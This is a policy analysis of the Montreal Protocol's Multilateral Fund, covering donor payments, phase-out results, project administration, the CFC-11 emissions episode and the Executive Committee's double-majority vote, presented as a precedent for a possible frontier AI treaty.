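# Why the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund delivered, and what a frontier AI agreement could copy

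## What the Fund is and what it delivered

The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, it also pays them to cut back a newer group of refrigerants that do not damage ozone but warm the climate. Developed countries supply the money, and a committee with equal numbers of seats for developed and developing countries decides how to spend it. The committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and allocated about $4.5 billion in grants by June 2026, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

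Treaty members often promise a state money, technology or access as an inducement to join or comply. Many such promises have been kept late or not at all. Donors to the Multilateral Fund largely kept theirs for more than three decades, so the Fund is a natural precedent to study when designing a frontier AI agreement, a possible treaty to limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. Such a treaty might need the consent of states that see little to gain from restraint unless they are offered something in return. But copying the Fund makes sense only if one knows which of its features made it succeed.

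### From Montreal to London

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) served for decades as refrigerants, aerosol propellants and foam-blowing agents. They are cheap, non-toxic and stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine breaks down ozone in a chain of reactions and is then free to start again. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), scientists began to warn of this in the early 1970s. They feared harms including skin cancers, cataracts, weaker immune systems and damage to crops and ocean life.

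The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. It also froze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The parties tightened the timetable in 1990 and 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the new limits allowed developed countries a quarter of their 1986 CFC consumption from 1994 and, apart from essential uses, none from 1996. The treaty defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can measure it at factories and ports without inspecting refrigerators.

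Developing countries got easier terms. Under Article 5 of the Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances (the chemicals that the treaty limits) per person a year could delay each step by ten years and use more in the meantime. Countries that qualify are called "Article 5 countries". They got the delay partly out of fairness, since they had caused little of the damage, and partly because most of their people did not yet own a refrigerator.

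Delay alone did not satisfy India or China, and neither joined. Both were building refrigeration industries on CFCs that they could make themselves, while a few chemical companies in rich countries held the know-how for the substitutes, which cost more. Their governments argued that the industrialised countries had caused the problem and should pay to fix it. The 1987 text committed countries to "facilitate" aid and access to technology but named no sum and no body to provide it. India and China's absence was a serious problem for the countries that had joined, because the two had well over a third of the world's people and their growing demand could cancel much of the other countries' cuts. Few other developing countries had joined either. According to GAO's *International Environment* (1997), a report by the audit office of the United States Congress, it was clear by 1990 that ozone-depleting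 substances could not be eliminated without developing countries.

In London in June 1990, the parties adopted an amendment that created the Fund. Donors were to meet the incremental costs of Article 5 countries, meaning the extra cost of complying after any savings, and to help them obtain the substitute technology on fair terms. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, an addition aimed at India and China. The new preamble recorded that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable", a reason for confidence that few financial promises in treaties can match. An interim version of the Fund began work on 1 January 1991, before the amendment was in force. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 13 more developing countries joined within a year of the London meeting.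 China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By May 1997, GAO counted 110 developing countries in total.

### How money reaches a factory

Every three years the parties decide on a replenishment, which sets the Fund's budget and each donor country's share of it. Donors pay the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the Fund's treasurer, in cash or in promissory notes that the Fund cashes later. They may also spend up to a fifth of their share on projects of their own. For example, a refrigerator factory in an Article 5 country might use CFCs both as the coolant and to blow the insulating foam. Its government draws up a national plan for ending CFC use, often through an ozone office that the Fund also pays for. One of four implementing agencies (UNEP, the United Nations Development Programme, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank) then works out what converting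 the factory would cost. The Fund's secretariat checks the proposal, the Executive Committee of seven donor and seven Article 5 countries approves a sum, and the agency uses it to pay for new equipment and training. The same process funds courses and testing kits for customs offices, which have to recognise illegal refrigerant at the border.

### Whether donors paid

"Delivered" here means that donors paid what they had agreed to pay, that the money bought the reductions the Fund expected, and that recipient countries met their obligations under the treaty. A fund could succeed at one of these and fail at another if, for example, donors paid promptly for projects that achieved nothing.

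The Fund's early payment record was good, and states of the former Soviet bloc owed most of what went unpaid. In 1996 the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth put actual contributions for 1991 to 1995 at about $480 million of the $536 million agreed, or roughly nine-tenths. Russia owed $47 million, Ukraine $10 million, Belarus $2.8 million and Poland $2.3 million. Those four debts add up to slightly more than the gap between the two totals, so the totals are approximate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, an official note on the Fund's finances with figures up to 1996, gives the unpaid amount for the same five years as $64.7 million, which would put the share paid at 88 per cent. The note forecast that only $1.4 million of the unpaid money would ever arrive.

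When the Soviet Union, a party to the Protocol, broke up in 1991, its successors inherited bills they could not afford because their economies were shrinking. An Indian industry observer complained to Down To Earth that Russia owed money to the ozone fund while receiving $40 million from the Global Environment Facility to phase out its own CFC aerosols. The Facility is a separate fund that helps former centrally planned economies with the same task. Some of the debts also had a weak legal basis. Nearly all of what Poland owed had accumulated before it ratified the amendment that created the Fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex X*.

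Western donors sometimes paid late. Eleven parties were late with their 1991 contributions, and only four of them were in the former Soviet Union or eastern Europe, according to an early Ozone Secretariat note. Figures GAO published for 31 January 1997 show which parties still owed the most for the Fund's first six years.

| Donor country | Agreed, 1991–1996 ($ million) | Unpaid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
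| Russia | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Japan | 98.5 | 21.7 |
| United States | 173.8 | 19.3 |
| Ukraine | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Italy | 34.0 | 5.4 |
| Canada | 24.9 | 5.2 |
| Belarus | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Poland | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| All 49 donors, including disputed amounts | 687.9 | 138.1 |

On these figures donors had paid only 80 per cent, but the shortfall included both late payments and money that would never arrive. The United States cleared its debt that May, while Russia, Belarus and several smaller successor states had paid nothing. For 1997 the parties cut the list of contributors from 49 to 34, mainly by removing countries that had not ratified the London Amendment. This tidied the accounts but raised no money.

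Donors' payment record looks better over a longer period. ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), an outside review that the parties commissioned, found that donors had paid over 92 per cent of undisputed contributions for 1991 to 2003, although 20 of the 51 donors still owed money. GAO's *International Environmental Agreements* (2002) found that American assistance fell 6 per cent short of the amount pledged under the Montreal Protocol, compared with 25 per cent under the climate convention.

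The Fund's income from 1991 to May 2025 was $5.06 billion (Multilateral Fund, 2025), compared with $5.14 billion in pledges up to 2025. Income includes interest, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are close enough to make large-scale default unlikely. Funding has weakened since then. The United States stopped paying in 2025, and the budget that the parties agreed in November 2026 is $695 million, down from just under $1 billion for the previous period. Nearly half of the new budget is carried over from that period.

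### What the money bought

The Fund measures its results in ODP tonnes, which weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. In the Fund's sixth year, its results on that measure gave reason for doubt. The projects the committee had approved by May 1997 were supposed to remove 84,000 ODP tonnes of annual use, about 40 per cent of all consumption in Article 5 countries. But by the end of 1996, GAO reported, the actual reduction was 20,487 tonnes. Agencies had completed 688 of 1,537 projects and spent $197 million of the $485 million approved for them. Some firms had tried to renegotiate after approval or struggled to raise their own share of the cost. Others waited for the committee to approve their competitors' projects, or for their government to pass regulations.

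Most of the backlog cleared in time. The Multilateral Fund reported in 2025 that its projects had eliminated 498,605 ODP tonnes of production and consumption, against 488,766 planned. The surplus comes entirely from halons, of which projects eliminated about 88,500 tonnes against a planned 68,500. Excluding halons, projects had eliminated about 410,000 of the 420,000 tonnes planned, or 98 per cent, and some work was still under way. That is a strong result by the standards of foreign aid, even allowing for the figures being self-reported. Asia and the Pacific received 61 per cent of the money and accounted for 82 per cent of the tonnes eliminated, because the big producers and users were there.

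The Multilateral Fund's newer task, cutting the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), has barely begun. CFCs were the first generation of refrigerants, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, replaced many of them. HFCs, the third generation, do not damage ozone but warm the climate strongly. In 2025 the Fund could report the removal of only 895 of the 12,180 tonnes of HFC consumption that approved projects are to eliminate.

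The Executive Committee still had $594 million available in May 2025. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, wants faster cuts, and its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called the underspending a missed opportunity. The committee has continued to approve grants since then. At a single meeting in July 2026, it approved $111 million for projects in 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

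### Whether recipients met their obligations

Article 5 countries faced their first limit on CFCs in 1999 and had to eliminate them by 2010. They have completed the phase-out of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and, except for exempted uses, the fumigant methyl bromide. The Multilateral Fund expects them to phase out HCFCs by 2030. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out worldwide. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which has no motive to exaggerate progress, agrees that developing countries are ahead of the required cuts in HCFCs, though it is concerned that HCFC production has exceeded consumption every year since 2014.

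Breaches occur, but they are few for a treaty with 198 parties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), which covers the parties' meeting that month, says that 194 parties had submitted their 2024 data by the end of October. North Korea had repeatedly exceeded its HCFC limits, and the other parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it, the first time they had gone so far. Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia were in breach of their new HFC obligations, while Libya had returned to compliance.

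A more serious doubt is that the parties judge compliance largely by what governments report about themselves. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years after production had supposedly ended, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Those emissions then fell sharply. For HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC manufacture and a very strong greenhouse gas, the Ozone Secretariat described a continuing gap between reported emissions and the amounts that instruments detect in the air. The phase-out is real, because concentrations of the main CFCs are falling, but the claim that it is complete rests on government reports.

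### Did the Fund cause it?

A country that took the Fund's money and met its target may have done so because of other pressures, and there were several in the 1990s. The Protocol restricted trade in controlled substances with countries that stayed outside it, and factories in rich countries stopped making CFCs for their own markets. Refrigerator exporters had to follow their customers away from CFCs, and substitutes became cheaper and more familiar. The Fund's own rules provide some evidence that payment was not always necessary. The Fund covers incremental costs only in proportion to local ownership. In an example GAO gives, a plant that is 40 per cent owned by a multinational can claim 60 per cent of the cost. Owners of partly foreign-owned plants had to find the rest, and those plants gave up CFCs as well.

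High compliance may also be due more to easy targets than to the Fund's help. Governments prefer to sign obligations they expect to meet, and these gave countries a long delay and allowed them to increase use first.

The best evidence for the Fund is that most developing countries stayed out of the treaty while it offered them only extra time to comply, and joined once it offered money, as India and China had asked. But trade restrictions took effect in the same years and made staying out more expensive, so even this evidence doesn't isolate the Fund's effect. The Fund probably mattered a good deal to membership, but it is harder to say how many of the half-million tonnes would have been phased out without it.

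Comparing the Fund with six other promises can help explain why it delivered. If a feature of the Fund also appears in a promise that failed, that feature cannot be enough by itself to make a promise succeed.

- Developed countries undertook in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, and on the official count reached that level two years late.
- The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with a changing climate, was to live on a levy on carbon credits, and much of that income vanished when the price of credits collapsed.
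- The Green Climate Fund lost a major donor in January 2026, when the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026) gave notice that the country was leaving both the fund and its board.
- The Global Environment Facility has survived since 1991 and serves several treaties, but it depends on voluntary pledges that some large donors have paid late.
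- Under a 1994 agreement an international consortium was to build North Korea two nuclear power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, and it gave up the project with neither finished.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, promises its members help with the peaceful uses of biology but set up no fund to provide it.

Some explanations for the Fund's better record credit its design, such as the expert secretariat and small committee that could turn money into finished projects, or the voting rule that kept donors and recipients from outvoting each other. Others point to circumstances. The bill was small, substitute chemicals were already on the market or close to it, and American chemical companies stood to gain from selling them. Another credits the treaty's structure, which tied payment to obligation and made trade harder for countries that stayed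 out. An AI treaty could copy the voting rule word for word, but a cheap substitute for whatever it restricts would have to exist already or be invented.

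## How the Executive Committee and its secretariat turn money into results

The simplest explanation for the Fund's record is good administration, which would mean that the Executive Committee and its secretariat kept costs down and made sure the cuts they paid for were real. They have done better at controlling costs than at checking the cuts.

### How a factory gets its grant

A hypothetical refrigerator factory in an Article 5 country in the late 1990s uses 80 tonnes of CFC a year. Its owners deal with the national ozone office instead of applying to the Fund themselves. The office is a small government unit that gathers the country's data, drafts regulations and knows which firms use the chemicals. According to ICF Consulting, the Fund had paid for such offices in 131 countries by the end of 2003. When the firm evaluated the Fund again in 2012, it rated support for ozone offices and similar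 institutions as the most effective kind of project outside direct investment.

A government must write a national plan, called a country programme, with one of the agencies before it can ask for investment money. The programme lists the ozone-depleting substances the country makes and uses, what the alternatives would cost and how quickly firms could change over. The government must also submit an action plan with the laws it intends to pass. Kelly (2004) recalled in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, a review for the World Bank's evaluation department, that many early programmes were poor and that governments felt little commitment to them. By the mid-1990s this was holding up projects.

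An agency then turns the factory's needs into a costed proposal. Agencies charge for this work and for managing the project afterwards. According to the Multilateral Fund, their fees account for $450 million, or about a tenth, of the $4.28 billion the committee had approved by mid-2025.

The secretariat reviews the proposal before the committee sees it, checking whether the costs are eligible, whether another agency is already paying for the same work and whether the factory is old enough to qualify. For HFCs, most countries can claim only for capacity that existed on 1 January 2020. Without a cut-off date, a company could build a factory that used the old chemical and then ask for money to convert it.

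The committee receives proposals in two groups. Those with no outstanding dispute go on a list for "blanket approval", which members can approve as a whole, and members discuss the rest individually. At two five-day meetings, in December 2024 and May 2025, the committee approved 369 projects and activities worth $153 million. The committee's fourteen member governments could not have examined that many proposals line by line in ten days, so they relied heavily on the secretariat.

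That reliance gives the staff considerable influence. They judge proposals largely by precedent, and ICF Consulting noted in 2004 that new committee members found the precedents hard to learn. The parties elect the committee each year, while the secretariat's staff tend to stay. *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by MOPAN, a network of 19 governments that fund international organisations, counted this staff continuity among the Fund's strengths because it had built trust between the staff, the committee and the agencies.

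### What the grant covers

The Fund pays incremental cost, which for the invented factory works out as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital cost | $1,000,000 |
| Extra operating cost | + $200,000 |
| Savings | − $50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,150,000 |
| Deduction for 20% foreign ownership | − $230,000 |
| Grant | $920,000 |
| Grant per kilogram of CFC (80,000 kg) | $11.50 |

The capital cost might include new foam machinery, plus ventilation and gas alarms if the new foam-blowing agent is flammable. The extra operating cost includes more expensive refrigerant and parts. The Fund covers this cost only for a limited period, after which the company pays it. The savings might come from a cheaper blowing agent.

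The committee also limits what it will pay per kilogram. In 1995 it set the threshold for domestic refrigeration at $13.76, so this factory could have received up to $1,100,800, and its grant is well below that. A wholly local factory with identical costs would have needed $14.38 a kilogram and would have had to cover $49,200 itself.

The HFC guidelines that the committee agreed in December 2024 use the same figure of $13.76, with no adjustment for three decades of inflation. They allow $16.50 for commercial refrigeration and $9.00 for polyurethane foam. Small firms can get more because they spread the cost of a machine over fewer kilograms. But a company does not count as small if it makes over 40,000 units of equipment a year or is partly owned by a multinational, however little HFC it uses.

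Thresholds save the committee many arguments about what price is reasonable, but they may also encourage applicants to ask for the maximum. World Bank staff told Kelly that, because of the thresholds, certain kinds of project would always cost the Fund the same amount whichever agency ran them. This suggests that at least some proposals were priced up to the limit. Still, ICF Consulting found in 2012 that completed projects had cost slightly less per tonne on average than the committee expected at approval.

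Agreeing on the rules can take much longer than applying them. When the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, they asked the committee to write guidelines for HFC funding within two years. The committee took eight, and even then it postponed part of the method for calculating each country's eligible consumption.

### Paying for national cuts

In its first decade the Fund concentrated on large factories, which were easy to find and yielded large reductions per grant. Thousands of small workshops remained, and preparing a separate proposal for each would have cost too much. Funding one factory at a time had also encouraged some firms to wait for their competitors to act first.

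In March 2001 the committee began encouraging governments to sign agreements covering a whole industry or the whole country, an approach based partly on the World Bank's experience. The government accepts annual limits on consumption or production that fall over time, and the committee promises a total sum in instalments. The government has more freedom to decide how to make the cuts. It can also set a single date for banning the old chemical, so that no firm gains by holding out.

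The largest early agreements paid for the closure of chemical plants. According to Kelly, the committee awarded China $150 million to end the production of 45,000 tonnes of CFCs over 11 years, and India $82 million to end more than 22,000 tonnes. That is about $3.30 a kilogram for China and at most $3.70 for India, far less than the invented refrigerator factory receives. But a country that closes its CFC plant still has to convert the factories that bought from it, so it pays for both the closure and the conversions.

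To receive its next instalment, a government must report on what it did with the last one and submit a plan for the coming period. Independent verifiers check whether the country stayed within its limits. The committee also withholds a tenth of the funding for refrigerator and air-conditioner servicing until the final year of a country's plan to end HCFC use, according to TEAP (2026), a costing by the Protocol's expert Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

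The standard agreement also includes a penalty. If a country exceeds its limit, the committee may deduct a fixed sum for each excess kilogram, up to the value of the instalment the country is requesting. At a hypothetical rate of $20 a kilogram, a country that exceeded its limit by 5 tonnes could lose $100,000. Because the deduction is optional, the committee can take account of a war or a genuine mistake, but a government can also hope to persuade it to waive the penalty.

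The Fund pays up to $30,000 to verify a small country's HFC consumption, which is over a fifth of the $135,000 basic grant that the smallest users get to meet their first reduction target. Because verifying every small country would be expensive, the secretariat draws up a list each year of those due for verification, choosing from countries that have an instalment coming and have not yet received money for a check.

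An agreement produces a real cut only if its limit is lower than what the country would have used anyway, and many of the new HFC plans look weak on this test. According to a comparison by the Environmental Investigation Agency for the committee's July 2026 meeting, 69 of the 84 approved plans set limits for 2029 above the country's average consumption in 2020 to 2022 (EIA, 2026).

The cause lies in the treaty. A developing country's HFC baseline includes an allowance equal to 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline, because many firms were expected to replace HCFCs with HFCs. A country that averaged 1,000 units of HFCs in the baseline years and has an allowance of 650 would have a baseline of 1,650. Its limit after a 10 per cent cut would be 1,485, so it could increase its use by almost half and still collect every instalment. The agreement may be slowing growth in HFC use, but verification cannot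 show whether it is.

Some governments have promised more than they had to. Egypt plans a 15 per cent cut by 2029, and Lebanon plans cuts of 15 per cent by 2029 and 40 per cent by 2032, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025).

### What evaluators found

Outside evaluators have repeatedly judged that the Fund works. Kelly and her team attended a committee meeting in 2003 and interviewed officials, members and agency staff. ICF Consulting's 2004 study graded performance in 23 areas on a five-point scale. The firm's second study, finished in 2012, drew on interviews with 16 Article 5 countries and nine others, meetings with all four agencies, and the secretariat's project database. MOPAN assessed the period from 2017 to mid-2019 using 64 documents, interviews with the secretariat and agencies, and a survey of partners in 26 countries.

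These methods can show how well an organisation runs, but they are much less suited to showing whether factories would have converted without a grant, because none of them compares funded factories with similar ones that received nothing. The evaluations were also small. UNEP's *Decision XXII/2* capped the 2012 study's budget at $200,000, when the Fund had already spent billions.

Another complication with Kelly's study is that a World Bank department was assessing the Bank's own work, although it reports to the Bank's board and not to its managers. She found that the Bank had achieved about 70 per cent of the targeted reductions with roughly 40 per cent of the money, but the Bank worked mainly with big factories in big countries. A Danish consultancy, COWIconsult, had compared the agencies in 1995 and found no significant difference in cost-effectiveness once it allowed for project size.

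The evaluators viewed the Fund's cost control positively. Kelly credited the review process with keeping ineligible costs out of grants, which left more money for other projects. MOPAN called the Fund very cost-conscious and praised its narrow focus on treaty targets.

Projects were slow, though. They took 31 months on average instead of the planned 20, according to ICF Consulting's 2012 study. Eight years later, MOPAN still listed delays as a problem, along with burdensome reporting and outdated computer systems. Article 5 countries had a long time to comply, which limited the damage. A factory that converted 11 months late could still be years ahead of the national deadline.

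ICF Consulting found in 2004 that some donors had missed payments because the treasurer had never sent them a request. It also found that the secretariat's studies of delayed projects did not always lead to advice on how to avoid similar delays.

MOPAN made a similar complaint about the Fund's own evaluations, which presented findings without explaining them or raising hard questions. Project proposals did not spell out the risks or the assumptions on which lasting results depended. In 2025, after running the multibillion-dollar fund for over three decades, the committee responded with a policy that separates evaluation from routine monitoring and gives it to an officer with more independence.

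### Did learning from trials matter most?

Charles Sabel, a legal scholar at Columbia University, and David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argue in their book *Fixing the Climate* that the Protocol worked because its institutions helped companies and regulators experiment, and then helped others learn which experiments had succeeded. The International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* (2022) summarises their argument.

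Their argument starts from how little governments agreed on in 1987. Negotiators differed about how dangerous ozone loss was, and nobody knew how every industry would manage without CFCs. The treaty therefore set targets without prescribing methods. Chemical companies, equipment makers and local regulators had to find solutions where they would use them, under pressure from possible trade penalties and public alarm. Regular monitoring showed what worked, so the parties could then tighten the targets. On this view, diplomacy mostly follows practical problem-solving, and a treaty works best when it organises the search for solutions.

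Parts of the Fund's history fit this account well. The Fund shifted to national agreements after the World Bank had tried grouping small firms and planning for whole sectors. It paid for field trials of alternatives to methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, because a method that suits one crop and climate may fail in another. The HFC guidelines cover some research needed to adapt new refrigerants, and the committee intends to review parts of the guidelines in 2028 based on experience.

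The committee has also been willing to end projects. The Fund supported a project at Petra Engineering Industries in Jordan to switch the company's large rooftop air conditioners from an HFC to propane. In December 2024 the committee invited a revised proposal under which the company would instead use the equipment to make propane chillers, at no extra cost to the Fund. Six months later the committee asked the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the agency in charge, to return the unspent money.

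Organised learning seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the Fund's success, because the Fund was not good at recording and sharing its lessons. MOPAN found that learning in the Fund was "tacit rather than explicit and systematic", and ICF Consulting had seen much the same weakness in 2004. Knowledge seems to have spread mainly through people. The secretariat's staff stayed for years, the same four agencies worked in dozens of countries, and officials from neighbouring ozone offices met in regional networks.

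Much of the Fund's work needed little experimentation. About two-fifths of the tonnage it has eliminated was production, and shutting a chemical plant is a known procedure once its customers have an alternative. Companies in rich countries had also worked out many of the conversions before the Fund paid for them elsewhere. Learning probably mattered most for small firms, farming and servicing, where standard designs did not fit. It is harder to credit learning with the plant closures in China and India.

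### The CFC-11 that reappeared

China shut its last large CFC plants in 2007, ahead of the treaty deadline and under the agreement the Fund had paid for. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the United States National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone appeared to be making CFC-11 again.

The evidence came from air samples taken at remote stations around the world. CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about half a century, so once emissions are low its concentration should fall at a fairly steady rate. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres also widened, which suggested a source in the north. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the increase.

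Two groups then narrowed down the source. EIA investigators contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam, and 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes carries air from the Chinese mainland. They matched each spike in CFC-11 with the path the air had taken. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and that this explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. For many other regions, few stations could detect emissions, so the origin of the rest remained uncertain.

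The treaty system worked in the sense that exposure led to a quick correction. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers across the country and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014 to 2018 average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

However, the Fund's own checks had not exposed anything. Its verifiers examined declared plants and official records, which reveal little about unregistered workshops. ICF Consulting had pointed out in 2012, just as CFC-11 emissions began to rise, that verifiers had too little access to information on the ground. MOPAN described the Fund's results as sustainable "until the recent CFC-11 revelations". After a factory closes and the payments for closing it end, the incentive to make a cheap banned chemical can last as long as people want to buy it.

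The Fund has been slow to act on the lesson. In July 2026, eight years after Montzka's paper, the committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional air monitoring and brought in the World Meteorological Organization as a new implementing agency, according to the Multilateral Fund. It approved a further $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running. The sums are small for a fund of this size, especially as independent measurement revealed the most serious known breach of a phase-out the Fund had financed.

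A similar problem could already exist for HCFCs. Between 2014 and 2024, developing countries produced 19,976 ODP tonnes more than they consumed, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. That would be enough for 1.7 years of use at the level the treaty permitted for 2025. Some of the surplus may be legitimate stock or the result of poor record-keeping. Companies are also allowed to make unlimited HCFCs as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, and any they divert can enter the refrigerant market illegally. The committee now reviews a verification report on Chinese HCFC production and a Chinese investigation of feedstock use.

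### The same structure at the Green Climate Fund

A professional secretariat and an evenly divided board do not seem to be enough to make a fund succeed, since the Green Climate Fund has both but has not matched the Multilateral Fund's record. Its secretariat is in South Korea, and its 24 board seats are split equally between developed and developing countries. It reports to the parties of the climate convention, much as the Executive Committee reports to those of the Montreal Protocol.

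The Green Climate Fund started far more slowly than the Multilateral Fund, which began operating six months after the London meeting. Governments agreed to create the Green Climate Fund in December 2010, and its board approved the first projects in November 2015. Later decisions were slow too. In July 2018 a board meeting in South Korea ended without approving a single project, and the fund's director resigned. When Mafalda Duarte became director in 2023, proposals typically needed about two years to win approval, and she set out to reduce this to nine months. By contrast, ICF Consulting concluded in 2012 that the Multilateral Fund had already cut the time allowed for each stage of submission about as far as it could.

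The two funds differ less clearly in how much of the promised money donors paid. In 2014 governments pledged $10.3 billion for the Green Climate Fund's first round. The United States promised $3 billion and eventually paid $2 billion, so at most about nine-tenths of the total arrived. The Multilateral Fund collected a similar share in its first five years. The gap opened with the Green Climate Fund's round for 2024 to 2027. Pledges for that round had reached $12.8 billion by the end of 2023, including $3 billion from the United States, which paid none of it. Even if every other donor pays in full, the round will bring in no more than 77 per cent of those pledges. In early 2025, about a year before it left the fund, the United States cancelled the $4 billion it still owed from both rounds. It also stopped paying the Multilateral Fund that year, so expert staff and careful accounts protected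 neither fund from a change in US policy.

Administration can explain more of the difference in speed, but only in combination with the kind of work each fund does. The Multilateral Fund's secretariat reviews similar factories using a short list of chemicals, and it can compare each request with a price per kilogram and a legal deadline. The Green Climate Fund finances solar farms, flood defences, drought-resistant crops and much else, through more than a hundred partner organisations, while the Multilateral Fund uses four main agencies. The Green Climate Fund's board has no common unit for comparing the value of a sea wall with that of a wind farm, and its recipients have no detailed timetable of cuts that a grant could be measured against. A new fund could copy the Multilateral Fund's committee and staffing exactly and still be slow if its members had not first agreed on what results they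 were paying for and how to measure them.

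## Equal seats and the double-majority vote

The Green Climate Fund's board originally had no voting procedure, so any member could block a decision by withholding consent. In 2018 the American member blocked a Chinese project, although the United States had not paid $2 billion of its own pledge, according to The Fiji Times' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. Britain had refused a year earlier to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. The board later agreed to let an 80 per cent majority settle such disputes.

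The Multilateral Fund has had a double-majority voting rule since 1990. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, a short official description, credits the rule with ensuring that neither donors nor recipients dominate. This suggests that donors may have paid, and recipients cooperated, because neither group could impose spending decisions or terms on the other.

### The rule and its arithmetic

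Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*, the committee decides by consensus whenever possible. If every effort at consensus fails, a decision needs "a two-thirds majority of the Parties present and voting", including a majority of the Article 5 members and a majority of the donor members. The wording of this double-majority rule has not changed since the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund*, which the parties adopted in 1990. Each group chooses its own seven members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year.

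When all fourteen members vote, a two-thirds majority requires ten votes. Each group has seven members, so at least three of those votes must come from each group. Requiring a majority in each group raises that minimum to four.

| Donors in favour | Article 5 members in favour | Total | Two-thirds? | Majority of each group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 9 | No | No | Fails |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Yes | No | Fails |
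| 6 | 4 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | No | Yes | Fails |

The group majorities therefore change the result only when all seven members of one group vote in favour and three of the other group join them. In 2025, for example, the donor members were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden and the United States, according to the Multilateral Fund. If all seven had won over Argentina, Kyrgyzstan and Togo, they would have had the ten votes they needed, but Bahrain, China, Cuba and Lesotho, the other four of the seven Article 5 members, could still have stopped them. The group majorities exclude only 70 of the 1,471 combinations of members that add up to ten votes or more.

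Any five members can block a decision, and so can any four from the same group. The equal seats and the two-thirds threshold provide most of each group's protection against being outvoted by the other. If the donors had ten seats and the Article 5 countries four, the donors could reach two-thirds alone, and only the requirement for a majority in each group would protect the Article 5 countries.

Abstentions make the group majorities more important. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee* apply the rules of the full Meeting of the Parties wherever they have no provision of their own. Those rules, set out in the Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties*, count only countries that vote yes or no as "present and voting". If four Article 5 members abstained, ten members would be voting and seven votes would make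 two-thirds. The seven donors could then reach the threshold even if the other three Article 5 members voted no, and only the requirement for a majority in each group would stop the decision from passing.

It is unclear how abstentions by Article 5 members count, because the words "present and voting" appear after the donor group but not after the Article 5 group. Suppose four of the seven Article 5 members abstain and the other three vote with the donors. The decision passes if the rule requires a majority of those voting, but fails if it requires a majority of all seven. The first reading is more likely, because Article 10 of the Protocol, which sets the same double majority for the parties' own decisions about the Fund, puts the phrase after both groups.

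### A vote that nobody has called

The committee has never had to settle the point. UNFCCC's *Factsheets on selected existing funds* (2011), a background note by the climate convention's staff for the designers of the Green Climate Fund, records that the committee had never taken a vote.

The Executive Committee has probably not held a vote since. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Megumi Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, hoped the parties could fill a vacancy without what would have been the first vote under the Montreal Protocol. She was talking about the full membership, but a vote in the committee would also have been a vote under the Protocol.

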